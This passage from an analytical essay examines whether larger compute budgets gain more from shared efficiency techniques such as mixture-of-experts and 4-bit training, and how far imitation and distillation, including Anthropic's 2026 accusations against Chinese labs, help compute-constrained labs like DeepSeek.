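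A technique that stays at DeepSeek for this reason doesn't give it a lasting lead. Overlapping communication with computation helped DeepSeek recover speed it had lost to slower links, and a rival with faster links had lost less. In the earlier formula, the technique raises r, the number of operations a chip completes per hour, on chips where r would otherwise be unusually low.

Nvidia's 4-bit training is one technique that depends on unrestricted hardware. Nvidia says its GB300 systems have a peak speed three times as high at 4-bit precision as at 8-bit. The H800 has no circuits for 4-bit multiplication, so a lab with only H800s can't get this speedup even if it knows the full recipe.

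### How much spread, and how fast

The table measures each lag from the first DeepSeek publication to the adopter's document.

| Adopter and model | Technique | First published by DeepSeek | Adopter's document | Lag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Nano | Small and shared experts | January 2024 | December 2025 | 23 months | Cites DeepSeek |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 family | GRPO | February 2024 | December 2025 | 22 months | Cites DeepSeek |
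| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Super | Multi-token prediction | December 2024 | April 2026 | 16 months | Cites DeepSeek and Meta |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Many experts with a shared one | January 2024 | April 2025 | 15 months | Similar design, press report |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Many experts, few active | January 2024 | August 2025 | 19 months | Loosely similar design |
| Mistral AI, Large 3 | Small experts | January 2024 | December 2025 | 23 months | Very similar design |

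Some of these lags are probably overstated, because a company may have used a technique in an earlier model. Nvidia publishes reports only when it releases a new model, which can be many months after it decides on the design. But the table also leaves out cases where a rival never adopted a technique. For example, multi-head latent attention has no entry for OpenAI or Nvidia. Averaging only the successful transfers therefore makes adoption look more complete than it was.

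Lags of 15 to 23 months are close to the break-even lag of 20 months for a lab with ten times its rival's compute, but the break-even calculation assumes that every gain comes from the constrained lab. That assumption fails here because Nvidia developed LatentMoE and its 4-bit recipe during the same period, and DeepSeek itself started from Google's and Meta's ideas. Frontier labs may also have shorter lags than Nvidia, since they may have had equivalent methods before DeepSeek published anything.

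The results of OpenAI's open models suggest that one frontier lab wasn't far behind on efficiency, wherever its techniques came from. OpenAI reports that the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800s, which calculate at the same speed, and DeepSeek then needed more compute to turn V3 into R1. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, OpenAI's run would have cost about $4.2 million, compared with $5.6 million for V3. Without using tools, OpenAI's model scored 95.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest and 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The original R1 scored 79.8% and 71.5%, according to Epoch AI.

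About seven months after R1, OpenAI had a model that beat it on both tests with less chip time. But two reasoning tests are weak evidence of broader knowledge, and OpenAI had seven more months of progress across the field to draw on. It may also have trained the model on outputs from its larger models, whose chip time isn't included in the 2.1 million hours. Still, the result roughly fits Amodei's prediction that US companies would soon match DeepSeek's costs mainly through their own progress.

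Compute can still predict capability without any copying, as long as the labs with the most compute are about as efficient as rivals with less. Nvidia is the only well-documented public case of a company borrowing these techniques. Several other designs are similar but could have come from older Google work, so there is little evidence that frontier labs copied. There is also no public record of a technique that gave DeepSeek a large advantage and that its better-resourced rivals demonstrably failed to match.

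## Whether larger budgets gain more from the same technique

The simple formula gives a technique the same multiplier in every training run, so two labs that both use it stay as far apart as before. But some techniques may save more in large runs than in small ones. A lab with a larger budget would then gain more than DeepSeek from a method DeepSeek invented and published. Other techniques may save less in large runs, and sharing those would narrow the gap.

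### A multiplier that varies with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single multiplier with a function, f(C), called the compute-equivalent gain. A model trained by the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as one trained by the old method with compute C. For example, if f is 4 at 10²⁴ FLOP, the new method needs 2.5×10²³ FLOP to match a 10²⁴ FLOP run of the old one.

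In the earlier example, lab A has 10²⁶ FLOP and a score of 60, and lab B has 10²⁵ FLOP and a score of 50. If both adopt a technique for which f is 4 at 4×10²⁵ FLOP and 8 at 8×10²⁶, B's run is equivalent to 4×10²⁵ FLOP of the old method, and A's to 8×10²⁶. The table compares this growing multiplier with a constant one and a shrinking one.

| Multiplier | A's run is worth | B's run is worth | Score of A | Score of B | Gap |
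|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new technique | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 4x for both | 4×10²⁶ | 4×10²⁵ | 66 | 56 | 10 |
| Grows: 8x for A, 4x for B | 8×10²⁶ | 4×10²⁵ | 69 | 56 | 13 |
| Shrinks: 2x for A, 4x for B | 2×10²⁶ | 4×10²⁵ | 63 | 56 | 7 |

Even if a technique multiplies effective compute by less at larger budgets, the lab with the larger budget stays ahead, provided that a larger run with the technique still gives a better model than a smaller one.

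Whether larger budgets gain more from a new method depends on how steeply loss falls with compute under the old and new methods. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−α₁) under the old method and C^(−α₂) under the new one. Then f(C), the factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed to match the old method at budget C, is proportional to C^(1−α₁/α₂). If the exponents are equal, f is constant. If α₂ is larger, f grows with C, and a tenfold compute gap between two labs using the new method is equivalent to a gap of 10^(α₂/α₁) under the old one.

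### Experiments on older changes

Gundlach and colleagues first measured small improvements to the Transformer, one at a time, on a model with 3.6 million parameters. Moving the normalisation step gave a 1.87x efficiency gain, a better optimiser 1.67x, rotary position embeddings 1.44x and a newer activation function 1.17x. Learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

Four of these changes together gave a gain of 1.33x, while multiplying their separate gains predicts 3.55x. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit. Including the switch to the Transformer from its predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the total gain was 7.9x, compared with a predicted 21.7x.

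They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, whereas a Transformer can look back at every earlier token. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The fitted exponents relating reducible loss to compute are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so a tenfold compute gap between two labs using Transformers has the same effect on reducible loss as a gap of about 24-fold between two labs using LSTMs. By contrast, old and modern Transformers had almost the same exponent, as did Transformers trained with different optimizers.

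The other scale-dependent change was in how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that size and data should grow about equally. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the two approaches are equally efficient at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the newer one is 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3×10²² FLOP and about 7 times as efficient at 10²³.

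At 1.3×10²² FLOP, their estimate of a large training budget in 2023, the gains multiply as follows:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (data and size) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Because the gains multiply, the authors measure each change's share of the total in logarithms. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88%. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations might give only a 20x gain. The authors conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones.

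This is good evidence that Transformers scale better than LSTMs, but the 3,360x figure is a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and took about 2×10¹⁷ FLOP to train by the standard formula, about 1/65,000 of the budget in the estimate. Making the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger changes the total to 485x or 35,860x, respectively, even if the curves still fit at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The authors also found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might shrink the Transformer's advantage. Despite these uncertainties, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the log gain in their tests.

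The more serious problem with applying the 88% to DeepSeek and its rivals is that it covers Transformers and Chinchilla. Every lab in the dispute already uses Transformers and has known about Chinchilla for years. The value of a compute lead today already includes the advantage these changes gave to large budgets, so that advantage is weak evidence of what happens when labs share DeepSeek's techniques. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on mixture-of-experts. They assumed a flat 2x gain based on older papers and left a proper scaling study to future work.

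The measured gain also depends on the baseline. In their model, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to dense Transformers, because the gain over dense Transformers is 2x at every scale. A comparison between current labs needs the second kind of baseline, the design they would otherwise use.

### Compute-dependent innovations

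*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) classifies mixture-of-experts, the Transformer, sparse attention and multi-query attention as "compute-dependent", meaning that their main benefits appear only with a lot of compute. It classifies rotary position embeddings, layer normalisation and FlashAttention as compute-independent.

Some compute-independent and compute-dependent techniques were tested on small GPT-2-style models of two sizes. The three compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of up to 3.5x. The compute-dependent techniques did worse than the baseline in the smaller model and about as well as the baseline in the larger one. Josephson, a co-author, guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of all past gains.

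Critics object that multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent innovation in the experiments. Its purpose is to save memory when a model generates text, so a test of training loss would miss most of its benefit. Josephson says the team chose techniques it could feasibly implement, which ruled out a full mixture-of-experts model, and that the classifications rest partly on the literature.

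The literature they use suggests that larger models gain more from mixture-of-experts, but it doesn't settle the question. They point out that mostly very large models use the technique, and that the overhead of routing could outweigh the benefit in a small one. Their gain of about 7x comes from Google's Switch Transformer at a single scale, so it can't show whether the gain grows. Labs might also prefer mixture-of-experts for large models because it makes them cheaper to run. The saving from sparse attention depends directly on the length of the text, so a small lab that trains on long documents gets it too.

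Compute could also matter for finding these techniques, because a constrained lab may discard one that looks useless in a small experiment. Tom Davidson, whom Josephson cites, replies that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson answers that a leading lab's "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. But the larger of the two original Transformer models took only about 2×10¹⁹ FLOP to train, by Sanderson and colleagues' figures, so a small group can find a scale-dependent technique if its gain is already visible at that size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that such techniques become harder to miss as budgets grow, because even a poor implementation beats the old method by a wide margin. That would help a lab with more compute independently discover what a rival with less kept secret, which would shorten the adoption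 lag.

### Mixture-of-experts at larger budgets

More direct evidence comes from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that also develops AI models. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, on budgets of up to 3×10²⁰ FLOP. They measured how much more compute a dense model needed to reach the same loss as a mixture-of-experts model. The mixture-of-experts model's advantage was larger when it used a smaller share of its experts, and for any given design it grew with the compute budget.

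They fitted a formula to these results. For a design that uses 3.1% of its experts at a time, at close to the best expert size, it gives:

| Training compute | Saving over a dense model |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 4.5x |
| 10²² FLOP | 7.2x |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 11.5x |

To test the formula, the researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion, each on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute, as the formula predicted. It used about 5×10²¹ FLOP, some 17 times the largest budget used for the fit. No such test supports the 10²⁴ row. For DeepSeek-V3's design and training compute, the formula gives an efficiency gain of about 12x, but V3 used 11,000 times as much compute as the largest fitted run.

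If these results hold, replacing Gundlach and colleagues' flat 2x with 7x would raise their total to nearly 12,000x and the scale-dependent share to about 97%. The gap between labs would change much less, because mixture-of-experts can save a lot of compute at every large budget. In Tian and colleagues' formula, the saving grows by about 26% for each tenfold increase in compute. If both labs adopt mixture-of-experts, a 10-to-1 gap becomes about 12.6 to 1 in dense-model terms, and a 10-point lead becomes 11 points.

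Other work also suggests that larger budgets gain more, but it doesn't support the size of the gains in the table. Forethought cites another scaling study, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which estimated a 20x saving at 10²⁰ FLOP, more than four times the table's figure. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) tests a refinement in which the router can send a token to "null" experts that do nothing, so some tokens use less compute than others. It reports gains "more pronounced at larger compute scales".

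A constant multiplier also has some theoretical support. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same scaling exponents for mixture-of-experts models as for dense models when size is measured in active parameters. Routing adds an overhead that depends on the number of experts and how many each token uses. If this is right, adding experts can mainly shift the loss curve without making it steeper, so a tenfold gap in compute would stay tenfold. The theory rests on simplifying assumptions, so I give more weight to Tian and colleagues' measurements within the range they tested.

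None of these figures includes the time chips spend waiting for data. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) criticises mixture-of-experts scaling laws for leaving out how efficiently a real cluster can run the resulting designs. Communication between experts could reduce the gain at the largest scales, or favour labs with faster networks.

The gain from data filtering may shrink as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, found that removing poor text helps small training runs but that with enough compute it is best to filter nothing. If so, a constrained lab gains more from careful filtering than a leader does. There is much less evidence on reinforcement learning. Forethought expects its gains to grow with scale, since a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward its successes, but knows of no study that measures this cleanly.

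### Low precision at larger budgets

Low-precision training speeds up each chip but adds rounding errors. Whether larger budgets gain more from it depends on whether those errors matter more as models improve.

Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that some of the damage from quantization never goes away. In a simplified example, the best value for a weight is 0.25, but the model can use only whole numbers, the nearest of which is 0. Training keeps pushing the weight's high-precision master copy upward until it rounds to 1, then pushes it back down. The weight spends a quarter of its time at 1, the worse value, however long training lasts.

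Their formula therefore adds fixed errors to the loss:

L = (A(ρ_N·N)^(−α) + B(ρ_D·D)^(−β))^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the loss that no model can remove. Low precision has the same effect as reducing N and D, through ρ_N and ρ_D, and a larger model or more data can make up for that. Rounding causes the error ε_f when the model makes predictions and ε_b when it computes corrections, and no amount of scale removes these errors. The other constants come from fitting the curve.

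A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose 4-bit training is 1.67 times as fast as 8-bit training but adds a fixed 0.01 to the loss. Both numbers are illustrative. With the loss formula used earlier for diminishing returns, the net gain from switching to 4 bits is:

| Compute of the 8-bit run | Net multiplier from 4 bits |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 1.4x |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2x |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.9x |

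The loss penalty from training in 4 bits stays at 0.01 as budgets grow, while the rest of the reducible loss shrinks, so making up for the penalty takes a larger share of the compute. In this example, 4-bit training makes sense for a small lab but not for the largest labs.

Kim and colleagues reach a similar result with fitted numbers. If 4-bit training is 3 times as fast as 16-bit and 8-bit is 1.8 times as fast, the best choice changes from 4 to 8 bits at about 5×10²² FLOP. For the part of training that makes predictions, it changes at about 10²⁰ FLOP. Their models had at most 0.9 billion parameters, and the largest run took about 2×10²⁰ FLOP, so the switch at 5×10²² FLOP is a 250-fold extrapolation. They also compared only 4 and 8 bits at large budgets, so they don't show whether the gain from 8 bits over 16 shrinks too.

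Earlier scaling laws gave different answers. One cited by Kim and colleagues predicted that the best precision doesn't depend on the budget, but *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that this approach fitted floating-point training badly at low precision. *Quartet* (2025) mapped the model and data sizes at which 4-bit training is best, and models such as Llama 3 fell inside that region. Kim and colleagues' formula predicted the losses of *Quartet*'s own larger models with an eleventh of the squared error. This is some evidence for the formula, but those models had only 200 million parameters.

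*Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that the loss penalty from 4-bit training shrinks with compute, based on a fit to mixture-of-experts models with 10 to 324 million parameters. The efficiency multiplier may still fall as compute grows, because it stays constant only if the penalty shrinks as fast as the reducible loss, which halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. Longer runs with an improved 4-bit recipe showed no clear trend: the loss was 0.97% above the 16-bit loss in a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 1.85% and 1.39% above it in mixture-of-experts models with 7.9 billion and 124 billion parameters.

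Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is the best evidence that training in 4 bits can still be worthwhile in a large run. It took 6.6×10²⁴ FLOP, over a hundred times the budget at which Kim and colleagues expect 8 bits to become the better choice, and its measured penalty was below 0.4%. By the same loss formula, that penalty is equivalent to losing at most about a quarter of the compute, so 4 bits would still be worthwhile if they made training about 1.4 times as fast. On Nvidia's newest chips, 4 bits may also give more than the threefold speedup in the example above, which would raise the budget at which 8 bits become better. However, Nvidia sells those chips, and nobody has published a comparison at the scale of the largest frontier runs.

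### Who has the chips for 4-bit training

Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H800 and H200, can't speed up training with 4-bit multiplication, but its newer Blackwell chips can. US export rules restrict sales of Blackwell chips to China. Washington approved H200 sales there in January 2026, but The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reported in April that disagreements over terms had held up shipments.

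If a lab with ten times DeepSeek's chips trained 1.5 times as fast because it had 4-bit hardware, its lead in operations would grow from tenfold to fifteenfold. That increase would be worth nearly 2 more points in the example, before subtracting the effect of rounding errors. The advantage would come from money and export licences, even if 4-bit training worked better in small runs.

It isn't clear how far this applies to the Chinese models of 2026. According to The Straits Times, Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4's training, while DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips without saying whether export bans covered them. In June, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported a separate project that used about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to refine a finished model, which takes far less compute than pre-training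 one. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported at the time that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at running models but were struggling with training.

Technical evidence also suggests that Chinese labs have Blackwell chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, looked for traces of the random values that models' weights had before training. Different chip generations leave different numerical patterns in those values. Six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. The researchers reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

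The fingerprint shows which hardware created the starting weights, but a lab could in principle create them on one machine and train on others. Unemployment Labs accepts that the match doesn't prove Blackwell chips were used for training. The match also doesn't show how many of these chips the labs have, or whether they trained in 4 bits. But if the finding is right, the export rules have limited these labs' supply of 4-bit hardware without cutting it off, and their main disadvantage is still the number of chips they have.

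DeepSeek may soon depend less on Nvidia. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) say that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and describe software it released on September 30 to make its models work on Huawei's chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. In *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, Li (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's chips as the core hardware for training its next main model.

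Huawei's chips could eventually support 4-bit training as well. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias* finds that evenly spaced 4-bit numbers work better in its recipe than the unevenly spaced ones in Nvidia's format. Huawei's own 4-bit format uses even spacing, and the paper names the future Ascend 960 as a promising platform for the recipe. If the recipe works at scale on that chip, Chinese labs could get the speedup without Blackwell, though they would still need enough Ascend chips to train a frontier model.

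## How far imitation and distillation help constrained labs

Better-resourced labs can adopt most of the techniques a constrained lab publishes, but some savings are available only to a lab that is behind. A follower can reproduce a result a leader has already shown to be possible without repeating all of the leader's failed attempts. It can also use distillation, training its model on a stronger one's outputs. The lab with the best model has nobody to follow, so these savings narrow its lead.

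### Repeating a known result

Once one lab makes a breakthrough, others know it can be done and put more effort into it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Reasoning models are the clearest example. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. The true lag was probably longer, since OpenAI must have finished o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement.

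o1 showed users only its final answers, so rivals had to work out the training method themselves. DeepSeek seems to have been able to do this without copying any reasoning. As Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, points out, it trained one version of R1 from a pre-trained model using reinforcement learning alone. That version was less efficient to train and "slightly wonky", but it worked. The released R1 may be a less pure case of imitation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recalls that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning. Amodei took no position on such reports and took DeepSeek at its word about how it trained its models.

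Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute, but little of that difference comes from what DeepSeek saved through imitation by building a reasoning model second. Nearly all of it is between the base models, V3 and GPT-4o, because pre-training V3 accounts for over 80% of R1's total, and the speculative figure for o1 is based on the assumption that OpenAI added relatively little compute to GPT-4o.

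The way labs divide their research compute gives a better idea of that saving. For every unit of compute in final training runs, OpenAI used 10.4 units in total, Z.ai 8.1 and MiniMax 4.4. A follower that could skip everything except the final run could match the size of OpenAI's with about a tenth of the total compute, but followers still run many experiments. If imitation explained the whole difference between these labs' ratios and OpenAI's, it would cut the total compute needed for a given final run by a factor of about 1.3 for Z.ai and 2.4 for MiniMax.

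Even these multipliers may be too high. Without its video models, MiniMax's total would be about 8 units, and a poorer lab may run fewer experiments simply because it can't afford more. Epoch AI also doubts that imitation could make up for a tenfold gap. It cites research on other industries in which a 10% rise in rivals' research spending raised a firm's market value by 2% to 3%. That research measured market value rather than compute efficiency, but an effect of that size doesn't suggest that followers get most of the benefit of a leader's research without doing it themselves.

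### Whether the gap reopened after R1

Amodei thought R1 could match o1 because reinforcement learning for reasoning was still cheap, and he expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly. A lab with $100 million to train a model and a lab with $1 billion can both afford the best-known use of reinforcement learning if it costs $1 million, but only the richer lab can if it costs $300 million. He told ChinaTalk that several developers would soon make models of R1's quality very cheaply, while several, probably including DeepSeek, would spend much more on far stronger ones.

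He was right that reaching R1's quality would come to take less compute. In August 2025, OpenAI's larger open model, which took less chip time to train than V3, beat R1 on two reasoning tests. But he seems to have been wrong about how fast the gap would reopen. In April 2026, more than a year after R1, Epoch AI still found no large change in the gap between Chinese and US models on its Capabilities Index, and open models' lag behind the frontier stayed roughly constant.

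There were signs on narrower measures that the gap between US and Chinese labs was widening. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the gap may "actually be widening". Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, cites CritPt, a physics benchmark on which he says US labs are far ahead. He also thinks Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes them look a little closer to the frontier than they are.

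Amodei's mechanism could still be sound. Under it, the gap returns to whatever the labs' budgets imply, so if Chinese labs increased their own spending on reinforcement learning, the gap might not grow much after that. Interconnects says the Chinese labs' published research shows excellent infrastructure for reinforcement learning, despite their shortage of chips. These labs may also have kept up by learning from US models, which would hide the effect of a smaller budget.

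### What distillation saves

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match its teacher's full probability distribution. If the teacher gives "cat" a 70% chance of being the next word and "dog" 25%, the student learns both numbers. A company that sells access to a model normally returns only the text, so a rival sees only "cat". Most people now also use "distillation" for training on such text.

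DeepSeek showed what this can do when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and on the science questions of GPQA:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
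| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student used about a fifth of R1's operations per token and kept 95% of its score on MATH, but only 69% on GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI finds this difference suspicious because it suggests that the reduction depends heavily on the choice of test.

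Using distillation to teach the student models to reason took very little compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. By the standard formula for training compute, one pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8×10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one five-thousandth of the compute estimated for R1. But each student started as a Qwen model that Alibaba had already pre-trained, so a lab without a good base model would still have to train one.

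Evidence across a wider range of tasks points to smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens, and therefore about a sixth of the pre-training compute. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the savings from distillation.

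OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its larger ones, and they probably have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models are often worse at recalling facts. OpenAI has full access to the larger models, which an outside lab doesn't. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than the one it was distilled from could keep the same broad set of abilities.

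Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it. The saving could be much larger for a lab that cares about only a few skills. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Straits Times report on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, similarly says that distillation can preserve selected skills in cheaper systems but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

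### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of secretly collecting outputs from its Claude models to train their own. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic said the labs mainly targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. It also said that their rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from US models, and that people were wrong to read this progress as proof that innovation could defeat export controls.

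If Anthropic's accusation is right, some of the efficiency credited to constrained labs came from compute that richer rivals paid for. Anthropic has a motive to make the accusation, since it competes with these labs and supports the controls. Its records are good evidence that someone collected the data, but they can't show how much the data improved the resulting models.

Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to noticeably affect its next model. He estimated that the other two labs had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, which he thought could meaningfully improve a model. One of Olmo 3's post-training datasets, by comparison, had 20 billion. But he didn't think distillation was crucial to the labs' post-training. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs make a student worse, so using them well takes its own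 research.

DeepSeek's share comes to about 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the range Lambert used. That is close to the amount that taught the Qwen models to reason, but those models had no earlier reasoning training. DeepSeek already had R1 and its successors, so the same amount of data would have taught its models much less.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, which was 80 times its February figure. Lambert's argument from volume therefore no longer holds for DeepSeek. However, some of this traffic came from customers whose requests DeepSeek allegedly passed on to Claude, and DeepSeek may not have trained on all of it. The July exchanges also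 came too late to help DeepSeek's V4 models, which were released in April.

Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, but the September report gives no figures. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of similar conduct that month. These disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes.

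Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Chinese officials told their US counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calling the charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime was among the seven labs that Anthropic later named. These replies mostly defend distillation and offer no evidence about its effect.

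ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers a rough comparison. Its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Anthropic's list of seven labs doesn't include ByteDance. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro was inefficient for its size, as one would expect if distillation had helped the other labs. But this is only one company, and a lab with more compute may have had less need to be efficient.

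### What a lab still has to do itself

Beren, who works at the AI developer Zyphra, thinks people have oversold distillation. He says copied reasoning mostly gives a model a "cold start", and the large gains come later, when it practises on problems whose answers can be checked. In that stage the model has to learn from its own attempts, which a teacher's answers can't replace.

A model's initial ability still matters when it trains with GRPO, which rewards answers that beat their group's average. If every answer in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. For example, if a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and succeeds 0.1% of the time, only 1.6% of groups will contain a correct answer. If examples from a stronger model raise its success rate to 5%, 56% of groups will. After that, the model can improve from its own attempts, and more copied examples add less.

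A lab without a teacher model could generate many answers with its own model, keep the correct ones and train on those. Beren says this works but takes more compute. The lab could also pay human experts to write out their reasoning, as US labs do. He therefore doesn't think Chinese progress would slow massively if distillation stopped. He thinks the harder problems are building good practice tasks, checking answers reliably and keeping models from cheating.

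Anthropic's September report, published three months after Beren's essay, suggests that a stronger model can help with some of those problems too. It says Z.ai used Claude to grade outputs, filter training data and write tasks, and Alibaba used it to help build practice environments. Lambert doubts that such grading helps much. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says using a model as a grader is messy, and that these labs couldn't afford to use the strongest models that way.

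Lambert also thinks distillation is becoming less important as labs do more reinforcement learning. He expects it to help most when a lab enters a field, such as advanced physics, where it has little data of its own. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that research teams have struggled to update their methods to use newer teachers. If he and Beren are right, a constrained lab increasingly has to do the most valuable part of post-training itself.

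### Shortening the lag without passing the teacher

In the simple model, distillation is a multiplier that only the follower gets. Suppose lab A has ten times lab B's compute, the labs share all other techniques, a tenfold advantage is worth 10 points, and efficiency improves 4x a year. The table uses illustrative multipliers to show A's lead and how long B takes to reach A's present level.

| Value of distillation to B | A's lead | Time for B to reach A's present level |
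|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 20 months |
| 2x | 7 points | 14 months |
| 4x | 4 points | 8 months |
| 6x | 2 points | 4 months |

By this arithmetic, a multiplier above 10 would put B ahead, but distillation doesn't provide a fixed multiplier. It helps a lot when the teacher knows much more than the student, and its benefit shrinks towards zero as the student catches up, because there is less left to copy. B can therefore use distillation to get close to A, but needs something else to pass it.

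However, a student model can sometimes outperform its teacher on tasks with checkable answers. If the teacher solves a problem 60% of the time, B can train its model on only the correct solutions. But A can filter its own model's answers in the same way, so this doesn't favour B.

B could also learn from several teachers. Suppose one leading model scores 90 in coding and 70 in mathematics, and another scores 70 and 90, so both average 80. A student that learned each subject from the better teacher and kept 95% of its score would average 85.5, the highest of the three, though it would lead in neither subject. It would have to keep at least 89% to match the teachers' average. The largest Qwen student kept 87% to 97% of R1's scores, so this seems plausible on narrow tests, but it would be harder across everything a frontier model can do.

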